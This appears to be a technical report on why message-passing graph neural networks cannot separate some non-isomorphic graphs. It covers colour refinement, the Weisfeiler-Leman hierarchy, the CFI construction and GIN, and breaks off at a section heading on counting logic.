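# Why message-passing graph networks cannot separate some non-isomorphic graphs, and whether random node initialisation overcomes the limit

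## Graphs, isomorphism and message passing

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) and the links between them (edges), and makes a prediction about the whole graph or about single nodes. Chemists use these models on molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and analysts of social networks use them on people and their friendships. The common designs use message passing, in which the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every node and repeatedly recomputes it from the node's own vector and the vectors of its neighbours.

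Every message-passing network gives the same output for certain pairs of non-isomorphic graphs, whatever its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so training cannot remove this limit. They include every pair that colour refinement, a much older and simpler procedure, cannot tell apart. Random node initialisation fills some or all of each node's input vector with new random numbers on every run, which takes little extra computation. In theory this removes the limit, at least for graphs of a fixed size, but it takes experiments to find out whether trained networks benefit.

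### When two graphs are the same

A graph $G = (V, E)$ consists of a finite set $V$ of nodes and a set $E$ of edges, each joining two different nodes. Edges have no direction here, and two nodes share at most one edge. The graph has $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. The neighbours of a node $v$, written $N(v)$, are the nodes that share an edge with it, and the degree of $v$ is the number of its neighbours. A graph in which all nodes have the same degree is regular; any cycle is regular, with degree 2. Nodes may also carry features, such as the chemical element of an atom.

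A computer must store a graph's nodes in some order, but the order is arbitrary. Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in that order. More precisely, an isomorphism from $G$ to $H$ is a one-to-one matching between all the nodes of $G$ and all the nodes of $H$. Matched nodes have equal features, and two nodes share an edge in $G$ exactly when their matches share one in $H$.

A model of molecules should give the same prediction however the atoms are numbered. A function on graphs is invariant if it takes the same value on isomorphic graphs. The number of edges and the number of triangles are both invariants. A function that returns one value per node should instead be equivariant, meaning that if an isomorphism $f$ carries $G$ to $H$, the value at node $v$ of $G$ equals the value at node $f(v)$ of $H$. Degree is a simple example, because renumbering the nodes shuffles the list of degrees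 in the same way.

An equivariant function always yields an invariant one if we keep its values but ignore which node had which value. The result is a multiset, which records how many times each element occurs but not the order. For example, the degrees of a path on four nodes form the multiset $\{\!\{1, 1, 2, 2\}\!\}$, written in double braces. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, calls an invariant complete if it takes different values on every two graphs that are not isomorphic. The multiset of degrees is far from complete, and a complete invariant that a computer can evaluate quickly is surprisingly hard to find.

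No known algorithm decides in polynomial time whether two graphs are isomorphic. László Babai showed in 2015 that the problem can be solved in quasipolynomial time, or $\exp((\log n)^{O(1)})$ steps for graphs with $n$ nodes. The November 2026 preprint *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz) lowered the bound to $n^{O(\log n)}$, which equals $\exp(O((\log n)^2))$, whereas the earlier analysis had $(\log n)^3$ in the exponent.

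A neural network that gave equal outputs to isomorphic graphs and different outputs to all non-isomorphic ones would be an isomorphism test. *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) makes this point and therefore compares networks with colour refinement, a weaker test that is fast and usually right.

### One layer of message passing

Write $h_v^{(k)}$ for the vector of node $v$ after $k$ layers. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, layer $k$ does two things:

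$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big).$$

AGGREGATE condenses the multiset of the neighbours' vectors into a single vector $a_v^{(k)}$. A sum will do, or a mean, or a maximum taken coordinate by coordinate. COMBINE merges the result with the node's own previous vector, usually through a small neural network with trainable weights. After the last layer $K$, a prediction about the whole graph needs one more function, the readout:

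$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in V\}\!\}\big).$$

Summing all the node vectors is a common choice.

Each layer applies the same AGGREGATE and COMBINE functions, with the same weights, to every node. The number of weights therefore doesn't depend on the size of the graph, so one trained network can run on graphs with ten nodes or ten thousand. Sharing the functions also makes the layer equivariant, since the formula doesn't use node numbers, and the readout then makes the output invariant. The drawback is that the network receives a neighbourhood only as a multiset. Information travels one edge per layer, so after $k$ layers a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within $k$ steps of it.

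The recursion starts from an initial vector $h_v^{(0)}$ for each node $v$. If nodes have features, this is the feature vector of $v$. If they have none, *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants* (Huang and Villar, 2022) gives two options: set $h_v^{(0)} = 1$ for all nodes, or give each node an identifier, a value that no other node in the graph has. Theoretical work usually assumes the constant, which treats nodes as anonymous and preserves invariance. Identifiers make the network more powerful, but its output can then depend on which node gets which identifier. Random node initialisation is a way of assigning identifiers, since random real numbers are almost certain to be different for different nodes.

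### Colour refinement

Colour refinement is the one-dimensional case of the Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL for short; the higher-dimensional versions colour pairs or longer tuples of nodes. A colour is only a label, and all that matters is which nodes share one. The update rule, as Grohe writes it, is

$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \big(c^{(t)}(v), \{\!\{c^{(t)}(w) : w \in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

Morris, Fey and Kriege (2021), in *The Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Machine Learning with Graphs*, describe how to turn this into a test for two graphs $G$ and $H$, by running it on both in parallel:

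1. Colour every node by its features. If there are no features, give all nodes of both graphs the same colour.
2. Count how many nodes of each colour $G$ and $H$ have. If the counts differ for any colour, stop: the graphs are not isomorphic.
3. Recolour every node by the rule above, so that two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they had the same old colour and the same multiset of colours among their neighbours.
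4. If the number of colours in use has not grown, stop without a verdict. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each new colour includes the old one, so a group of nodes that share a colour can split but can never merge with another group. A graph with $n$ nodes can have at most $n$ colours, and every round before the last adds at least one, so the colouring settles in fewer than $n$ rounds. With $m$ edges, a good implementation needs only $O((n + m)\log n)$ steps. Two graphs with different colour counts cannot be isomorphic, but equal counts at the end do not show whether they are.

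A path on four nodes and a star on four nodes (one centre joined to three leaves) both have three edges, so counting nodes and edges does not distinguish them. All eight nodes start with the same colour. In the first round, nodes with different numbers of neighbours get different colours. The path has two end nodes with one neighbour each and two inner nodes with two, so it has two nodes of one colour and two of another. The star has three nodes with one neighbour and one with three. The colour counts differ, so the test stops and correctly distinguishes the two graphs.

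When nodes have no features, the first round only compares degrees, but later rounds can distinguish some graphs whose degrees match. For example, two trees on six nodes can each have a hub with three arms, of lengths 1, 1 and 3 in the first tree and 1, 2 and 2 in the second. Both trees have three nodes of degree 1, two of degree 2 and one of degree 3, so the first round finds no difference. The second round separates them because the hub's neighbours have degrees 1, 1 and 2 in the first tree and 1, 2 and 2 in the second.

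The cycle on six nodes, C6, and two separate triangles, 2C3, each have six nodes and six edges. They are not isomorphic, because C6 is connected and 2C3 is not. Every node in both graphs starts with the same colour and has two neighbours of that colour, so all twelve nodes still share a single colour after the first round. Further rounds would only repeat the first, so the test stops without distinguishing the graphs. Huang and Villar point out that the same thing happens with any two regular graphs that have the same number of nodes and the same degree.

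A message-passing network with constant inputs also cannot distinguish C6 from 2C3. All twelve nodes start with the same vector, and each has two neighbours. In every layer, each node aggregates two copies of the current vector and combines the result with its own copy, so all twelve vectors remain equal. The readout therefore receives six copies of the same vector from either graph and returns the same output. This holds for any choice of AGGREGATE, COMBINE and READOUT, and for any trained weights.

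We can check this by hand with a very simple network. Every node starts with the number 1, each layer adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own, and the readout sums the numbers of all the nodes.

| Pair of graphs | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path and star, 4 nodes | 10 and 10 | 26 and 28 | 68 and 76 |
| Trees with arms 1, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 2 | 16 and 16 | 46 and 46 | 132 and 134 |
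| C6 and 2C3 | 18 and 18 | 54 and 54 | 162 and 162 |

The graphs in the third row will never separate, however many layers one adds. Those in the first two rows do separate, but one layer later than under colour refinement. After one layer the nodes of the path hold 2, 3, 3, 2 and those of the star hold 4, 2, 2, 2. These multisets differ but have the same sum, so a readout that simply adds the numbers loses the difference. A readout that squared each number before adding would have kept it (26 against 28). A network can therefore miss a difference between graphs in two ways. Its particular functions may lose information that others would keep, or the information may never reach the node vectors. Better functions fix only the first problem.

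### Expressiveness, training and generalisation

A statement such as "this network can distinguish C6 from 2C3" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

Saying that a type of network can separate two graphs may mean that some setting of its weights gives different outputs on them. This is a claim about expressiveness, the range of functions that a type of network can compute, and a proof can settle it. If no setting works, training cannot find one, but a proof that one exists may rely on weights that training would never reach or on a network far too large to build. Such a proof may cover graphs of every size with one setting, or it may need a different setting, perhaps in a larger network, for each size.

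Whether training finds suitable weights is an empirical question. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the error on labelled examples, but it can stall or take too long to be practical. Xu and colleagues report some encouraging evidence for networks without random inputs. In their experiments on standard graph classification data, the network they designed to match colour refinement fitted its training examples almost perfectly, while less expressive designs often could not fit them.

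Generalisation is how well a network does on examples outside its training set, usually new graphs of the same sort. A good fit to the training examples does not guarantee it. In the same experiments, the more expressive networks also scored better on held-out graphs. However, Xu and colleagues remark that vectors from early layers, which carry less information about the structure, sometimes generalise better than those from later layers, so their readout uses all layers.

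With random node initialisation, each run of the network starts by sampling random values for all the nodes, so two runs on the same graph can give different answers. The network is therefore no longer strictly invariant. Grohe notes that it is still invariant in a probabilistic sense, because its output is a random variable with the same distribution for isomorphic graphs. But if that distribution is wide, the network could classify a graph correctly with the random values used in training and misclassify the same graph with a new sample.

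Suppose a network with random inputs has been trained on C6 and 2C3 and separates them reliably across random draws. A further test is whether the same weights can distinguish a cycle of sixty nodes from two cycles of thirty. The network can run on these graphs because its layers do not depend on the number of nodes. But no node in the larger graphs can receive evidence within three layers about which graph it belongs to, and a rule that looks for triangles, though adequate for the six-node graphs, cannot separate the larger pair.

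## Graph pairs that the Weisfeiler-Leman tests cannot separate (1968–1992)

Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published their test in 1968. They wanted to reduce a graph to a canonical form, a standard representation that is the same for all isomorphic copies. Kiefer (2022) points out in *A Study of Weisfeiler–Leman Colorings on Planar Graphs* that the original algorithm coloured pairs of nodes, so it was 2-WL rather than colour refinement. Methods that label single nodes were older. Weisfeiler (1976) reviews several of them in *On Construction and Identification of Graphs* and remarks that they do not divide the nodes of a regular graph at all.

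### Regular graphs and two molecules

The reason is the same as for C6 and 2C3. If $G$ and $H$ both have $n$ nodes, all of degree $d$ and without features, then all $2n$ nodes start with the same colour and each has $d$ neighbours of that colour, so no round can split them. The corners and edges of a cube form a graph with eight nodes of degree 3, and so do those of two separate tetrahedra, so colour refinement cannot separate that pair either.

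Grohe and Neuen (2020), in *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem*, give an algebraic test for when colour refinement fails to separate two graphs, which they credit to Tinhofer. Let $A$ and $B$ be the adjacency matrices of $G$ and $H$, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. An isomorphism is then a permutation matrix $X$ (one 1 in each row and column, otherwise zeros) with $AX = XB$. Colour refinement fails to separate $G$ from $H$ exactly when $AX = XB$ has a solution $X$ with non-negative entries, possibly fractions, in which every row and column sums to 1. If both graphs have $n$ nodes and every node has degree $d$, the matrix with $1/n$ in every entry is always a solution, because every entry of $AX$ and of $XB$ then equals $d/n$.

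Regularity isn't necessary for failure. Decalin and bicyclopentyl are two hydrocarbons with the same formula, C₁₀H₁₈. The carbon atoms of decalin form two six-membered rings that share a bond. Those of bicyclopentyl form two five-membered rings with a bond between them. Both graphs have ten nodes and eleven edges, and in both the nodes fall into three classes:

| Class | Nodes in each molecule | Neighbours of each node |
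|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | one P, two Q |
| Q | 4 | one P, one R |
| R | 4 | one Q, one R |

The two P nodes are the ends of the central bond. Colour refinement finds these classes in two rounds. The first separates P from the rest by degree, and the second separates Q from R because Q nodes have a P neighbour and R nodes don't. No class splits after that, because all nodes in a class have the same number of neighbours of each colour, in both molecules. The colour counts are 2, 4 and 4 in each molecule, so the test can't distinguish them. Adding the hydrogen atoms doesn't help, because in both molecules each P carbon carries one hydrogen and each Q or R carbon carries two.

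### Colouring pairs and longer tuples

Weisfeiler handled regular graphs by colouring pairs of nodes according to the two-step paths between them. One example in the 1976 book is a graph with ten nodes, all of degree 3, so no method based on single nodes could begin to distinguish them. Its ordered pairs start with three colours (a node with itself, an edge, a non-edge). The first round of refinement gives five colours, the second gives seventeen, and the third divides the nodes into groups of two, four and four.

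The general test, k-WL, colours ordered $k$-tuples of nodes, in which a node may appear more than once. For $k \geq 2$, it works as follows.

1. Give each tuple $(v_1, \dots, v_k)$ a starting colour that records which of its entries are the same node, which of them share an edge, and what features they have.
2. For every node $w$ of the graph, put $w$ in place of $v_1$, then in place of $v_2$, and so on, and list the colours of the $k$ resulting tuples in that order. This gives $n$ lists, one for each $w$.
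3. The new colour of the tuple consists of its old colour and the multiset of these $n$ lists.
4. Compare the colour counts of the two graphs after each round, and stop by the same rules as in colour refinement.

As a formula, the update is

$$c^{(t+1)}(v_1, \dots, v_k) = \Big(c^{(t)}(v_1, \dots, v_k),\ \{\!\!\{\big(c^{(t)}(w, v_2, \dots, v_k), \dots, c^{(t)}(v_1, \dots, v_{k-1}, w)\big) : w \in V\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

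The case $k = 2$ is Weisfeiler's construction. The list for $w$ then holds the colours of $(w, v_2)$ and $(v_1, w)$, the two steps of a path from $v_1$ to $v_2$ through $w$.

Increasing $k$ makes the test stronger but requires much more computation. A graph with a thousand nodes has a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992) put the running time at $O(k^2 n^{k+1} \log n)$ in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*. This is polynomial for any fixed $k$ but soon becomes impractical as $k$ grows.

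The version of $k$-WL above is the "folklore" one of Cai and colleagues. Another version, often called "oblivious", collects a separate multiset for each position: all colours of $(w, v_2, \dots, v_k)$ as $w$ varies, then all colours of $(v_1, w, v_3, \dots, v_k)$, and likewise for the other positions. Unlike the folklore version, it doesn't keep the colours for each $w$ together in a list. For pairs, the colours of $(w, v_2)$ over all $w$ depend only on $v_2$, and those of $(v_1, w)$ depend only on $v_1$, so the test doesn't record whether a single $w$ neighbours both. Huang and Villar show that oblivious 2-WL amounts to running colour refinement on each coordinate, and therefore has the same power as 1-WL. For $k \geq 2$, oblivious $(k+1)$-WL has the same power as folklore $k$-WL.

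| Folklore numbering | Oblivious numbering |
|---|---|
| 1-WL (colour refinement) | 1-WL and 2-WL |
| 2-WL | 3-WL |
| 3-WL | 4-WL |
| k-WL, for $k \geq 2$ | (k+1)-WL |

The rest of this report uses the folklore numbering. Much of the machine-learning literature, including the work of Morris and colleagues, uses the other numbering. For example, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, describe the hardest pairs in their test set BREC as indistinguishable by 4-WL, which is 3-WL in the folklore numbering.

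Folklore 2-WL separates C6 from 2C3 in a single round. Both graphs start with 6 pairs of a node with itself, 12 ordered pairs that are edges and 18 that are not. Every edge $(u, v)$ in 2C3 has exactly one node $w$ with an edge to both $u$ and $v$, the third corner of the triangle, while no edge in C6 has such a node. The 12 edge pairs of 2C3 therefore get a new colour that no pair in C6 has.

### Two strongly regular graphs

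In that first round, 2-WL improves on colour refinement by counting the common neighbours of two nodes. To find graphs that 2-WL cannot separate, we should look for ones in which this number is as uniform as the degree is in a regular graph. A graph is strongly regular with parameters $(n, d, \lambda, \mu)$ if it has $n$ nodes, all of degree $d$, every two adjacent nodes have exactly $\lambda$ common neighbours, and every two distinct non-adjacent nodes have exactly $\mu$. Such graphs were already a standard source of hard cases in the 1970s. Weisfeiler reports on a program meant to generate all of them with up to about thirty nodes. It finished the cases of 25, 26 and 28 nodes but ran out of time at 29.

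The 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph both have parameters $(16, 6, 2, 2)$. The nodes of the rook's graph are the squares of a 4×4 chessboard, and two squares are adjacent if they lie in the same row or column. The Shrikhande graph uses the same sixteen squares but wraps the board around, so that the last row borders the first and the last column borders the first. Each square is adjacent to the next and previous squares in its row, in its column, and along one diagonal direction, which is the same for every square.

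Equal parameters guarantee that 2-WL fails, because they already determine everything that its first round counts. Take a pair $(u, v)$ and sort the nodes $w$ other than $u$ and $v$ by their edges to the two:

| Pair $(u, v)$ | Adjacent to both | Only to $u$ | Only to $v$ | To neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | $\lambda = 2$ | $d - 1 - \lambda = 3$ | 3 | 6 |
| Distinct, not adjacent | $\mu = 2$ | $d - \mu = 4$ | 4 | 4 |

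For a pair $(v, v)$, the count is 6 neighbours and 9 others. So across both graphs, all edge pairs get one new colour, all non-edge pairs get another, and all single-node pairs get a third. No colour splits in the first round, so the test stops there. Both graphs have 16 single-node pairs, 96 edge pairs and 144 non-edge pairs, so the test cannot distinguish them.

The graphs are nevertheless different, and Grohe and Neuen give a difference that can be checked by hand. In the rook's graph, the six neighbours of any node and the edges among them form two separate triangles (2C3), one from the row and one from the column. In the Shrikhande graph they form a cycle of length six (C6), so the neighbourhoods in the two graphs are the same pair discussed earlier.

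The rook's graph therefore contains four mutually adjacent nodes (any row, for example), and the Shrikhande graph does not. 3-WL separates the two graphs in its first round, because three mutually adjacent nodes always have a fourth node adjacent to all of them in the rook's graph and never do in the Shrikhande graph.

Zdeněk Dvořák found the general rule behind these examples, and Grohe and Neuen also present it. A homomorphism from a small graph $F$ to $G$ sends each node of $F$ to a node of $G$ so that every edge of $F$ maps to an edge of $G$. k-WL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every $F$ of tree width at most $k$ has the same number of homomorphisms to both. Tree width measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree with at least one edge, 2 for a cycle and 3 for four mutually adjacent nodes. Bicyclopentyl contains a cycle of length five, whereas decalin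 has only cycles of even length, so the five-cycle has homomorphisms to bicyclopentyl but none to decalin. Since a cycle has tree width 2, 2-WL separates the two molecules.

### A failing pair for every k

Pairs that 3-WL or higher tests cannot separate are much harder to find. Weisfeiler and Leman had asked whether a slowly growing $k$ might solve graph isomorphism, at least for a special form of the method. Cai and colleagues recall that there was once good reason to conjecture that $k = O(\log n)$, or even a constant $k$, would be enough. A constant $k$ would have given a polynomial-time algorithm. Gary Miller had already shown that $k = \log n$ is enough for certain classes of strongly regular graphs.

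Their construction ended these hopes. It starts from a connected base graph $T$ in which every node has degree at least 2, and replaces each node by a gadget. For a node with $d$ edges, numbered 1 to $d$, the gadget contains

- two outer nodes $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each edge $i$;
- one middle node $m_S$ for each set $S$ of edges with an even number of members, adjacent to $a_i$ if $i$ is in $S$ and to $b_i$ if it is not.

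For $d = 3$ the even sets are $\emptyset$, $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so the gadget has four middle and six outer nodes. Swapping $a_i$ with $b_i$ for every $i$ in a set $F$ leaves the gadget unchanged if $F$ has an even number of members, because each middle node moves to the position of a middle node. If $F$ has an odd number of members, the swap is not a symmetry, because the middle nodes would have to correspond to odd sets, and the gadget has no middle nodes for those.

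For each edge of $T$ between $u$ and $v$, the gadgets for $u$ and $v$ each have two outer nodes, an $a$ node and a $b$ node. A straight connection joins the two $a$ nodes to each other and the two $b$ nodes to each other. A twisted connection joins each $a$ node to the other gadget's $b$ node. The first graph of the pair, $X(T)$, has only straight connections, and the second, $\tilde{X}(T)$, has exactly one twisted connection.

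The easiest case to picture is when $T$ is a triangle. A gadget for $d = 2$ is two parallel strands, $a_1$ to $a_2$ and $b_1$ to $b_2$, each through one middle node. Three gadgets with straight connections make two separate cycles of nine nodes. Twisting one connection joins each strand to the other, as in a Möbius strip, and makes a single cycle of eighteen. A second twist restores the two cycles.

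The same parity rule holds for every $T$. Two twists on edges that meet at a node $v$ cancel, because swapping $a$ with $b$ for both edges makes an even number of swaps, which is an automorphism of the gadget of $v$. So we can move a twist from one edge to the next without changing the graph up to isomorphism, and two twists disappear when they meet. A single twist can never disappear. Node colours, or small attachments that do the same job, would force any isomorphism from $X(T)$ to $\tilde{X}(T)$ to map gadgets to gadgets and pairs of outer nodes to pairs. Within each gadget, it would take $a$ to $b$ in an even number of pairs, so the total would be even. But each straight connection would contribute 0 or 2 such pairs and the twisted one would contribute 1, so the total would also be odd, and therefore no such isomorphism exists.

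To show that k-WL cannot detect the twist, Cai and colleagues turn the test into a game with $k + 1$ pairs of pebbles. Player I puts a pebble on a node of one graph, and Player II must put its partner on a node of the other. Player I can pick up pebbles and reuse them, and wins as soon as the pebbled nodes of the two graphs differ in their colours or in the edges between them. (In the full game, Player I first names a set of nodes and Player II answers with a set of the same size, but on these graphs the extra step does not help Player I.) Player I has a winning strategy exactly when k-WL separates the two graphs.

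We now choose a base graph $T$ in which deleting any $k + 1$ nodes leaves a connected piece containing more than half of the nodes of $T$. The pebbles touch at most $k + 1$ gadgets, so there is always such a piece free of pebbles, and Player II imagines the twist to be somewhere in it. When Player I moves a pebble, the large piece may change, but the old and new pieces overlap because each contains more than half of the nodes. Player II can therefore slide the twist into the overlap before answering. The pebbled parts of the two graphs always match, so Player I never wins.

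Suitable base graphs of degree 3 exist with a number of nodes proportional to $k$. So for every $k$ there is a pair of non-isomorphic graphs with $O(k)$ nodes, all of degree 3 in the final version, that k-WL cannot separate. The $k$ needed to separate two graphs can therefore grow in proportion to their size. It cannot grow faster than that, because n-WL trivially identifies every graph with $n$ nodes.

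These pairs are hard only for tests of this type. Cai and colleagues note that a different algorithm puts them in canonical form in linear time. Given any ordering of the nodes, one can label the first node of each outer pair $a$ and the second $b$, count the twisted gadgets and twisted connections, and check whether the total is odd. A test that treats nodes as anonymous cannot do this because it has no order to use.

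### Graphs that the tests do identify

Colour refinement almost never fails on a random graph in which each possible edge is present with probability one half. Babai, Erdős and Selkow (1980) prove this in *Random Graph Isomorphism* with an algorithm they call extremely naive. It takes the $r \approx 3 \log_2 n$ nodes of highest degree and fails if two of them have equal degrees. Otherwise, degree alone identifies each of these nodes, and every remaining node gets a code that records which of the $r$ nodes it is adjacent to. If all the codes differ, every node has a unique description, and comparing two graphs is trivial.

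Two given nodes have the same code with probability about $2^{-r}$, or $n^{-3}$, and there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs of nodes, so a clash is unlikely. Most of the risk comes from ties among the highest degrees. Overall, the algorithm fails with probability below $n^{-1/7}$ for large $n$. Colour refinement does at least as well, since its first round computes the degrees and its second round contains the codes. The bound shrinks slowly and is still about 0.14 at a million nodes, but Babai and colleagues report that Babai and Kučera soon showed that colour refinement itself fails with exponentially small probability. Colour refinement still fails on random regular graphs, but Grohe and Neuen cite a similar result for 2-WL, the next test in the hierarchy, which identifies almost all regular graphs of a given degree.

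These theorems have little bearing on molecules. A random graph of this kind has about half of all possible edges and a wide spread of degrees, while a carbon atom has at most four neighbours and rings repeat the same local pattern. A result about planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, is more useful for molecules. Cai and colleagues had left open whether planar graphs might need a $k$ of order $\sqrt{n}$. Martin Grohe later proved that some constant is enough, and an analysis of that proof gave 14. Kiefer, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer (2017) lowered this to 3 in *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Planar Graphs is at most 3*, proving that 3-WL separates every planar graph from every graph not isomorphic to it.

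The proof first reduces the problem to planar graphs that stay connected after the removal of any two nodes. In nearly all of these, giving two well-chosen nodes their own colours and then running ordinary colour refinement produces a different colour for every node. Kiefer and colleagues list the exceptions, among them the cube and the icosahedron, and 2-WL identifies each of those. The six-node cycle shows that 1-WL is not enough for planar graphs. Whether 2-WL is enough for all planar graphs was still open when Kiefer returned to the question in 2022.

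## The proof that message passing separates no more than colour refinement (2018–2020)

Before 2018, researchers judged graph neural networks almost entirely by their benchmark scores, and Xu and colleagues describe the design of new ones as mostly intuition and trial and error. An older method, the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel of 2011, runs colour refinement for a few rounds, counts the nodes of each colour and passes the counts to a standard classifier. Message-passing networks looked like a trainable version of the same idea. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues pointed out in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (2018) that it was unclear whether these networks had any theoretical advantage over such kernels. The few existing theorems about networks each dealt with one architecture.

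In October 2018 both groups independently answered part of this question by proving that trainable functions, although they can adapt to a task, never separate two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate.

### The induction over layers

Take any message-passing network and any two nodes $v$ and $w$, in the same graph or in different ones. The theorem is that if they have the same colour after $t$ rounds of colour refinement, they have the same vector after $t$ layers:

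$$c^{(t)}(v) = c^{(t)}(w) \implies h_v^{(t)} = h_w^{(t)}.$$

Grohe gives a short proof by induction on $t$.

1. For $t = 0$, the colour of a node records its features and its vector encodes those same features, so equal colours mean equal vectors. If there are no features, all nodes share one colour and one constant vector.
2. Now assume the claim for $t$, and suppose that $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. This colour consists of the node's previous colour and the multiset of its neighbours' previous colours, so $v$ and $w$ agree on both.
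3. Because their previous colours agree, the assumption gives $h_v^{(t)} = h_w^{(t)}$.
4. Because the multisets agree, we can pair each neighbour of $v$ with a neighbour of $w$ of the same colour, with none left over. By the assumption, paired neighbours have equal vectors, so the neighbours of $v$ and those of $w$ form the same multiset of vectors.
5. AGGREGATE therefore has the same input at both nodes and returns the same output. The same then goes for COMBINE, so $h_v^{(t+1)} = h_w^{(t+1)}$.

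The result for whole graphs follows from the one for nodes. If colour refinement does not separate $G$ from $H$, both have the same number of nodes of each colour after every round, so we can pair the nodes of $G$ with those of $H$ by colour. Paired nodes have equal vectors, so the readout receives the same multiset from either graph and returns the same output.

A node's vector is a function of its colour, and the weights only determine which function. Making the vectors longer does not change this. Extra layers do not help either, because they correspond to extra rounds, and the colouring settles in fewer than $n$ rounds. More training data can only change the weights, and the proof holds for all weights. Morris and colleagues compared an ordinary network with larger ones that keep vectors for sets of two or three nodes. Adding layers to the ordinary network until it had as many weights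 never improved its results. This fits the proof but is only weak support, because they used real molecules and social networks, where extra layers can fail to help for other reasons.

The proof also covers attention, in which a node weights its neighbours by comparing their vectors with its own, because the result still depends only on the node's vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors. Some networks scale each message by the degrees of the two nodes involved, which can give a node information about a neighbour's degree before the neighbour's vector includes it. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, notes that this puts the network one round ahead of colour refinement. The scaling does not help with pairs that colour refinement never separates.

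The proof requires that nodes of the same colour start with equal vectors, and that each layer receives the vectors of a node's neighbours as a multiset, without identifying the neighbours. Random node initialisation violates the first condition.

### Networks that match colour refinement

Many networks separate fewer graphs than colour refinement does. Xu and colleagues proved that a network matches colour refinement if AGGREGATE, COMBINE and READOUT are all injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Induction then also shows that nodes with different colours get different feature vectors, because such nodes differ in their previous colour or in the multiset of their neighbours' colours, and injective functions preserve either difference. With enough layers, such a network separates every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates.

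The choice of aggregation matters here. Suppose that neighbours come in two colours, $a$ with vector $(1, 0)$ and $b$ with vector $(0, 1)$:

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| $a, a, b, b$ | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| $a, b, b$ | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |

The sum counts each colour, so it gives all three neighbourhoods different values. The mean keeps only the proportions of the colours, and the maximum keeps only which colours occur. Changing the vectors for $a$ and $b$ would not help, because the mean over $a, b$ always equals the mean over $a, a, b, b$.

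Sums can lose information too, but a suitable encoding prevents it. The multisets $\{\!\{1,1,1,1,1\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,3\}\!\}$ both add up to 5. If we first replace each number $x$ by $10^{-x}$, the sums become 0.5 and 0.011. Each decimal place then gives the number of times one number occurs, provided there are at most nine neighbours. For larger neighbourhoods we use a larger base.

A network has to learn such an encoding, and one linear map followed by a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero) isn't enough. Without a constant term, it turns each number $x$ into $wx$ if the weight $w$ is positive and into 0 otherwise. The two multisets then give $5w$ and $5w$, or 0 and 0. Xu and colleagues therefore use a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least two layers. Their Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, has the update rule

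$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1 + \epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

The number $\epsilon$ distinguishes the node's own vector from those of its neighbours. With $\epsilon = 0$, a node with vector $a$ and a single neighbour with vector $b$ would get the same sum, $a + b$, as a node with vector $b$ and a single neighbour with vector $a$. Any irrational $\epsilon$ prevents all such clashes if the encoding uses rational numbers, as the decimal one does. To make a prediction about the whole graph, GIN sums the node vectors within each layer and joins the sums into one vector.

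The experiments used nine datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. One, REDDIT-BINARY, contains 2,000 online discussion threads split equally between two classes. Nodes are users without features, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. If every node starts with the same constant, mean aggregation keeps the vectors equal across all nodes and threads, and a mean readout then gives every thread the same output. The networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0%, while GIN reached 92.4%. Giving each node its degree as a feature raised the accuracy of a network with mean aggregation to 71.2%.

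In line with the upper bound, no network fitted the training data better than the subtree kernel, which uses the colours themselves. On new graphs, GIN was more accurate than the kernel on REDDIT-BINARY (92.4% against 81.0%) but less accurate on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds (82.7% against 86.0%). So two methods with about the same separating power can differ a good deal in accuracy. Fixing $\epsilon$ at 0 fitted the training data as well as learning it did, and gave slightly better results on new graphs.

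Morris and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist even for a simpler layer, a weighted sum followed by a fixed non-linear function. In both proofs the network depends on the size of the graphs. Grohe notes that, for graphs with up to $n$ nodes, the construction of Morris and colleagues needs a network of polynomial size and numbers whose length in bits grows linearly with $n$, while the digit encoding of Xu and colleagues needs numbers of exponential length and possibly an exponentially large network.

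The encoding also assumes that the possible features form a countable set, such as the chemical elements or the rational numbers. Jegelka reports that, for arbitrary real features, continuous encodings need vectors with at least as many coordinates as the largest number of neighbours. Random node initialisation produces such features.

### Logic with counting and two variables

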